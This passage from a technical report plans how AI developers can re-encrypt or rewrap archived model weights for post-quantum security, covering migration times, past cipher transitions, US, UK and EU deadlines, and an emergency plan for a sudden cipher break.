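10^15 / (5.7 × 10^9) + 10^15 / (6.9 × 10^9) ≈ 320,000 seconds

or about 3.7 days. This assumes that the new cipher runs as fast as AES, that the speed for one tensor holds for the whole archive, and that storage always delivers data in time. It also leaves out copying within memory and the check in step 6.

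The last two assumptions are the weakest. Some of the speeds in this table are round figures for typical equipment:

| Task | Speed | Time for one petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypt | 5.7 GB/s | 2.0 days |
| Encrypt | 6.9 GB/s | 1.7 days |
| Compute hashes | 2 GB/s | 5.8 days |
| Read or write over a 100-gigabit link | 12.5 GB/s | 22 hours |
| Read or write over a 10-gigabit link | 1.25 GB/s | 9.3 days |
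| Read with one tape drive | 0.4 GB/s | 29 days |
| Load and save with Zhu and colleagues' unoptimised software | 0.27 GB/s | 43 days |

With verification, the job decrypts everything twice and hashes it once, which brings the total computation to 11.5 days for one worker. Adding workers is an easy way to shorten this, and ten would finish in a little over a day.

Storage traffic is harder to speed up. The job reads the old petabyte, writes a new one and reads that back to check it. Over a 10-gigabit link, the two reads alone take almost 19 days, and serving clusters may need the same link. The developer also needs storage space for both versions. Working in batches of ten checkpoints limits the extra space to 20 TB, but staff then have to delete each old batch before starting the next, so they can't wait the month before deleting it.

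If each checkpoint also exists in a backup and at a second site, the job should encrypt it once and distribute the new ciphertext. Encrypting each copy separately would triple the computation and create three sets of keys to guard.

Rewrapping the same archive takes far less time. With 707 keys per checkpoint, there are 353,500 data keys, and each has to be unwrapped and wrapped again. An HSM that performs 1,000 operations per second would finish in about 12 minutes. A sensible rate limit would block this many operations in so short a time, so two people should approve a temporary exception for the migration job.

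Replacing HSMs could take far longer than any of this. If the existing devices can't run the new wrapping scheme, the developer must order new ones, test them, move the root key and retrain the custodians. A developer that needs formally validated devices may also have to wait for the US validation programme, which the June order tells NIST to speed up. A migration with three weeks of storage traffic could easily last a year because of the hardware. A forgotten tape would extend it further, because Y in Mosca's inequality runs until the last old copy is gone.

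### Why past replacements took decades

Official end dates for older algorithms show how slowly whole industries move:

| Change | Replacement available | End of the old algorithm | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES and Triple DES to AES | 2001 | 2024 | 23 |
| SHA-1 to SHA-2 | 2002 | 2030 (planned) | 28 |
| RSA signatures from 1,024 to 2,048 bits | 2000 | 2013 | 13 |

NIST approved Triple DES only in 1999, as a stopgap until AES was ready. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, so a signature on the fingerprint authenticates the whole file. After researchers found a weakness in SHA-1 in 2005, NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. But SHA-1 stayed in use because replacing it required cooperation. A server that changed its signatures would lose contact with any machine that supported only SHA-1. Barker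 and colleagues note that some protocols, including TLS, had to keep allowing it in certain cases.

The move to longer RSA keys took 13 years, even though it required no new algorithm. Many devices have a fixed key size, so their owners have to replace them to get a longer key.

The move to post-quantum cryptography is larger than any of these because it replaces all the common public-key schemes at once. According to MeriTalk, NIST estimates that past transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use, including the time vendors needed to build the algorithm into products and customers needed to buy and install them. In an early check on the current transition, the US Government Accountability Office found that none of 24 large agencies had fully completed all three steps it looked for: listing their vulnerable cryptography, estimating the cost of replacing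 it and testing the new schemes.

These figures overstate how long a single developer needs to re-encrypt its own archive, because an end date marks when the slowest users had to stop. A company that wrote and read its own archive could have moved it from Triple DES to AES in 2002. But an AI developer depends on suppliers for HSMs, attestation and firmware, and the figures are a fair guide to how long those take to migrate.

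### Government timetables

| Source | Whom it addresses | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order and budget office memo | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | Priority systems: key establishment by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031. The rest by 2035 |
| NIST's transition plan | Users of NIST standards, mainly agencies and their suppliers | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
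| US national security rules | Owners and vendors of military, intelligence and classified systems | New purchases from January 2027, older systems phased out by 2030 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Advice, mainly to large organisations | Plan by 2028, most important systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |
| EU roadmap | Member states | Start by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, most others by 2035 |

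Under the Office of Management and Budget's memo, federal agencies spend 2026 and 2027 on inventories and plans, run pilots until 2028, and migrate key establishment on priority systems by the end of 2030. Signatures follow in 2031. The 2030 deadline applies only to key establishment on priority systems, although Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the order moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

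Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that owners may keep using a method NIST has deprecated if they assess and accept the risk, while a disallowed method is prohibited for the stated purpose. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the final plan applies to RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, so switching to longer RSA keys would not postpone the date. MeriTalk describes disallowance as a ban on applying new protection with the old algorithm. On that reading, an agency could still open an old RSA-wrapped archive in 2036, and a thief with a quantum computer might be able to open it too.

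The budget office's memo tells agencies to avoid "symmetric-key-based protocols", but this probably doesn't rule out an archive that relies on AES alone. The phrase follows a list of public-key methods for exchanging keys and signing messages, so it probably refers to systems that set up connections with shared keys. Wrapping a stored key with AES involves no such protocol, and NIST's plan keeps AES.

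The National Security Agency's notice of 2 December 2026 made migration more urgent but kept the same dates, which ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* gives as 2027 for new purchases and 2030 for older systems. The notice warned that equipment bought without post-quantum protection could "require costly hardware replacement", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

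European dates are similar. Infosecurity Magazine gives the British agency's first and last milestones, and Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that American and British officials share the goal of the start of 2031. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, tracks national plans, including one in which the Czech cybersecurity agency asks for new key establishment by 2030 or soon after, but new firmware signatures as soon as possible.

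### Whether any deadline binds an AI developer

None of these timetables directly requires a private company to change how it encrypts its own model weights. The NSA says it does not want to dictate to organisations outside national security systems.

A developer is most likely to face a migration deadline through a government contract. The White House order calls for a proposed rule, due by 19 December 2026, that would require "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The order doesn't define that term. A developer that sells a chatbot to a government agency might have to upgrade only the service the agency uses, and not the developer's archive of old checkpoints. A developer that supplies models for classified networks has to meet the stricter national security requirements on those systems.

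Laws on AI cover the weights more directly but do not specify which ciphers to use. The EU's AI Act requires providers to protect the most capable general-purpose models with adequate cybersecurity. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law sets a date for replacing RSA wrapping, though a regulator might one day decide that it is inadequate.

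OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary joint statement in December 2026 supporting the U.S. government's call to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards, according to the Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). A company could honour the statement by upgrading its websites while leaving its archive as it is, so customers and regulators could reasonably ask the signatories when they plan to finish rewrapping their stored weights.

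Developers who rent cloud storage may get part of the upgrade without requesting it. The memo puts CISA and the Department of War in charge of migration at cloud providers that serve several agencies, and commercial customers often use the same key management services as those agencies.

### A plan for a sudden break

A scheduled migration can take a year, but a published attack on a cipher in use may leave only hours to respond. The first warning may also be vague. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, called the matter a big deal and said he couldn't yet share all the details. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption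 warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption but advised businesses to move quickly.

A developer can't convene a committee to interpret each such announcement, so one senior security officer, with a named deputy, should have the authority to stop transfers and take a model offline at any hour. A cryptographer from outside the company should be on call to judge the claim. Irreversible steps, such as destroying a key, should still need two people.

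The response can follow the quality of the evidence:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| An attack on a shortened cipher, or one that needs impossible resources | Review the normal migration plan |
| A credible warning without details | Take the reversible steps at once |
| Working code that recovers a full-size key | Carry out the whole plan |

Anthropic's attack on structured lattices belongs in the first row. The warning of 2 December belongs in the second, at least for connections that rely on elliptic curves alone.

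The developer should first cut off any route by which an attacker could get more ciphertext or record more keys. If someone breaks the key exchange, the developer should stop transfers between sites and stop releasing data keys over the affected connections. Inference can continue, because a running server already has its weights and needs the key service only when it restarts. If servers normally restart once a week, a three-day freeze on key releases would affect about 43 per cent of them, so staff should postpone planned restarts.

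If someone breaks AES, anyone who can copy an encrypted file may be able to read it. The operator then has to close any storage buckets that outsiders can reach, and stop replicating the archive to other sites and shipping tapes by courier. From then on, the archive's security depends on locked doors and isolated networks.

| Time | If the key exchange breaks | If AES breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Stop transfers and key releases, keep servers running, save the access logs | Disconnect stored files from outside networks, halt backups and shipments, save the access logs |
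| Days | Switch connections to another scheme or to hand-delivered keys, rewrap data keys that used the broken scheme | Protect the highest-ranked files with the reserve cipher, then the rest of the online archive |
| Months | Replace HSMs and chips that can't run the new scheme, retrieve and rewrap old backups | Re-encrypt tapes, replace self-encrypting drives and encrypted links between chips |

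In the second case, the quickest repair is to add a new layer of encryption over the existing ciphertext. If ChaCha20 takes three times as long as AES, one worker can add a ChaCha20 layer to the petabyte in about 5 days, compared with 7 for decrypting the data and encrypting it again. Ten workers could add the layer in half a day if storage were fast enough. The new layer's key must not depend on AES for protection, either in transit or in storage.

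Some equipment will have no update ready. The NSA advises operators to isolate such systems, temporarily use the agency's older set of algorithms and monitor the network for outdated cryptography, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*. The older set is a reasonable stopgap during a planned migration, but it still uses RSA and elliptic curves, so it won't help if either is broken.

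No plan can restore the secrecy of ciphertext that has already been stolen, because the stolen file contains everything needed to attack it. The owner can still use access logs to find out which files someone copied, and when. If one of them is a model trained on patients' notes, the hospital needs to know before the notes become public. If a stolen model has dangerous abilities, the developer should warn the government and the people who would have to defend against its misuse. The theft of a model that was at the frontier four years earlier may require no response.

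Staff should rehearse the plan at least once a year on a real model, including what to do if the person in charge can't be reached at night.

### Migrating now or waiting for settled standards

A developer could reasonably wait to migrate. NIST doesn't expect to finish its backup scheme, HQC, until 2027, and the Office of Management and Budget warns that NIST may recommend different parameters if cryptanalysis reveals weaknesses. New software also has more bugs than old software. A developer who migrates in 2026 might have to migrate again in 2029.

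Waiting also risks a loss that can't be reversed. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone copies an archive along with its RSA-wrapped keys. If a developer waits three years, there is a 5.9 per cent chance that someone will have made a copy with the weak wrapping. Whatever the true rate, later rewrapping can't protect that copy. Migrating now may mean rewrapping the keys again later, but for 500 checkpoints that takes only 12 minutes of HSM time and a few days of staff work.

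Cryptographers who reviewed the lattice result didn't advise anyone to stop migrating. According to the Free Press Journal, Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, pointed out that companies that paused would stay on RSA, which takes far fewer quantum resources to break. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended hybrids, which also partly address concerns about immature standards. NIST's final plan allows hybrids as a temporary measure, and Ivezic reports that the plan confirms a way for products with hybrid key exchange to pass federal validation.

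The migration differs for each part of the system. An archive inside one organisation can move from RSA to AES-256 key wrapping today. Connections can switch to a hybrid key exchange now and to another method later, since both ends run the developer's own software. Signatures on stored files can wait a few years.

New hardware is the only purchase worth delaying. If the existing hardware security modules can wrap keys with AES-256, it makes sense to keep them until a vendor commits in writing to supporting later cryptographic schemes.
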